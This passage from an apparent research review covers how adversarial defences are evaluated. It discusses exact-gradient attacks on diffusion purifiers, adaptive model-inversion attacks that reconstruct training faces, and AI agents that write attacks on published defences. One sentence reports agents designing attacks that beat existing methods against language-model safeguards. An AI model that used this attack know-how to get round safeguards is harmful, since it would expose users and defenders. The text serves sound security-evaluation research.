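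*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) computes the exact gradient using less memory but more time. The forward pass saves only the image and the random noise at each step. The backward pass recomputes one step at a time, finds its gradient, and multiplies it into the running product. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 20 random draws per attack step, the attack reduced accuracy to 45.69%.

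Randomness also makes an attack's success hard to measure. The same defence misclassified 11% of clean images when it purified each one once, so an attacker who resubmitted an image often enough might succeed without altering it. Du and colleagues warn that stopping at the first wrong answer makes an attack look too strong. They therefore purify each finished example 50 times and average the outputs. This raised clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33%, while accuracy under their attack was 42.75%. Using the same method, they measured 61.57% accuracy under an earlier attack, for which the reported figure was 46.88%.

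The simple form of BPDA, which computes the gradient as if the purifier left its input unchanged, is a poor substitute for the exact gradient of a diffusion purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares what different purifiers do to clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression return something close to the input, but diffusion purifiers make larger structured changes, so the approximation gives the wrong gradient. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests an attacker who also knows the random draws, and concludes that diffusion purifiers resist attack mainly through randomness and do little to remove the perturbation.

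Even so, 42.75% is far from the complete failure of the 2018 defences. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for a standard diffusion purifier under DiffBreak, a newer attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes to the image. DiffBreak limits these changes using a measure of visual similarity, not a cap on how much each pixel changes, so its result does not lower the upper bound at 8/255.

Computing demands still affect which tests researchers run. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a diffusion defence with only nine steps, which occupied two high-end graphics cards for two days and reduced accuracy to 14.1%. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests its own defence with BPDA and EOT because exact gradients require too much computation. BPDA's failure on image purifiers suggests that this defence could be much less robust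 than reported.

Wanting comparable results can also lead researchers to choose a weaker attack. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that AutoAttack succeeded less often against diffusion-based purification than PGD with averaged gradients. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges this but uses AutoAttack with full gradients to compare its purifier with adversarial training. The comparison probably favours the purifier, since AutoAttack measures the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network more accurately than that of a purifier.

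### The same error in privacy defences

A similar problem has appeared in research on model inversion, where an attacker with access to a trained face classifier tries to reconstruct recognisable faces of people in its training data. A defence is meant to lower the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier matches to the right person, but a low share may mean either that the model protects its data or only that the particular attack failed.

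Smith, Torp and Breuer note in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026) that researchers often test new defences using an attack with fixed settings, even when the defence alters the gradients the attack relies on. They changed the attack's loss function and made its initial learning rate ten times larger. On one standard set of faces, measured leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59, depending on the model.

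The largest increase was for NegLS, a defence that suppresses the attack's gradients. The share of matched reconstructions rose from 10.5% under the fixed attack to 69.2% under the adapted attacks, compared with a rise from 82.3% to 96.9% for an undefended model. Relative to that model, NegLS therefore seemed to reduce leakage by 87% under the fixed attack, but the reduction was only 29% under the adapted attacks.

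These percentages also depend on which classifier does the matching. For one adversarially trained model, an ordinary classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructions, while an adversarially trained classifier recognised 90.1% of the same images. Smith and colleagues do not treat either figure as the true rate, but they used the same classifier throughout when comparing fixed and adapted attacks, so that comparison does not require deciding which figure is right.

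### AI agents as attackers

The main drawback of adaptive attacks is the expert labour they require, and AI agents may be able to supply some of it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of published image-classifier defences and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must alter the images to fool the defence. The attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of what it was on the unaltered images.

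Their agent works in four stages:

1. Write code that runs the defence on an image and returns class probabilities.
2. Make that code differentiable.
3. Run FGSM to check that the gradient points somewhere useful.
4. Extend the attack to many steps.

The best model in the March 2025 version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. In one case the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient, the sum of the pixel values, which was nonzero but gave no useful direction. The agents never found the right fix for defences with obfuscated gradients. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

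By July 2025, the results had improved. In the conference version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the simplified ones, while several agents together broke 37% and 87%. These models are now more than a year old. Current agents are much better at long programming tasks, so they would probably break more. On a related problem, AI agents in *Claudini* (2026) designed attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods of attacking language-model safeguards.

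The 2020 argument against automated tools applies less directly to an agent that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it, because such an agent is not a fixed suite of attacks. The agents in the March 2025 test cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, cheap enough to try on every new one. A successful attack by an agent is as conclusive as one by a human expert. But the combined agents still failed on 63% of the real defences, often for reasons such as outdated code, so an agent's failure is weak evidence that a defence is robust.
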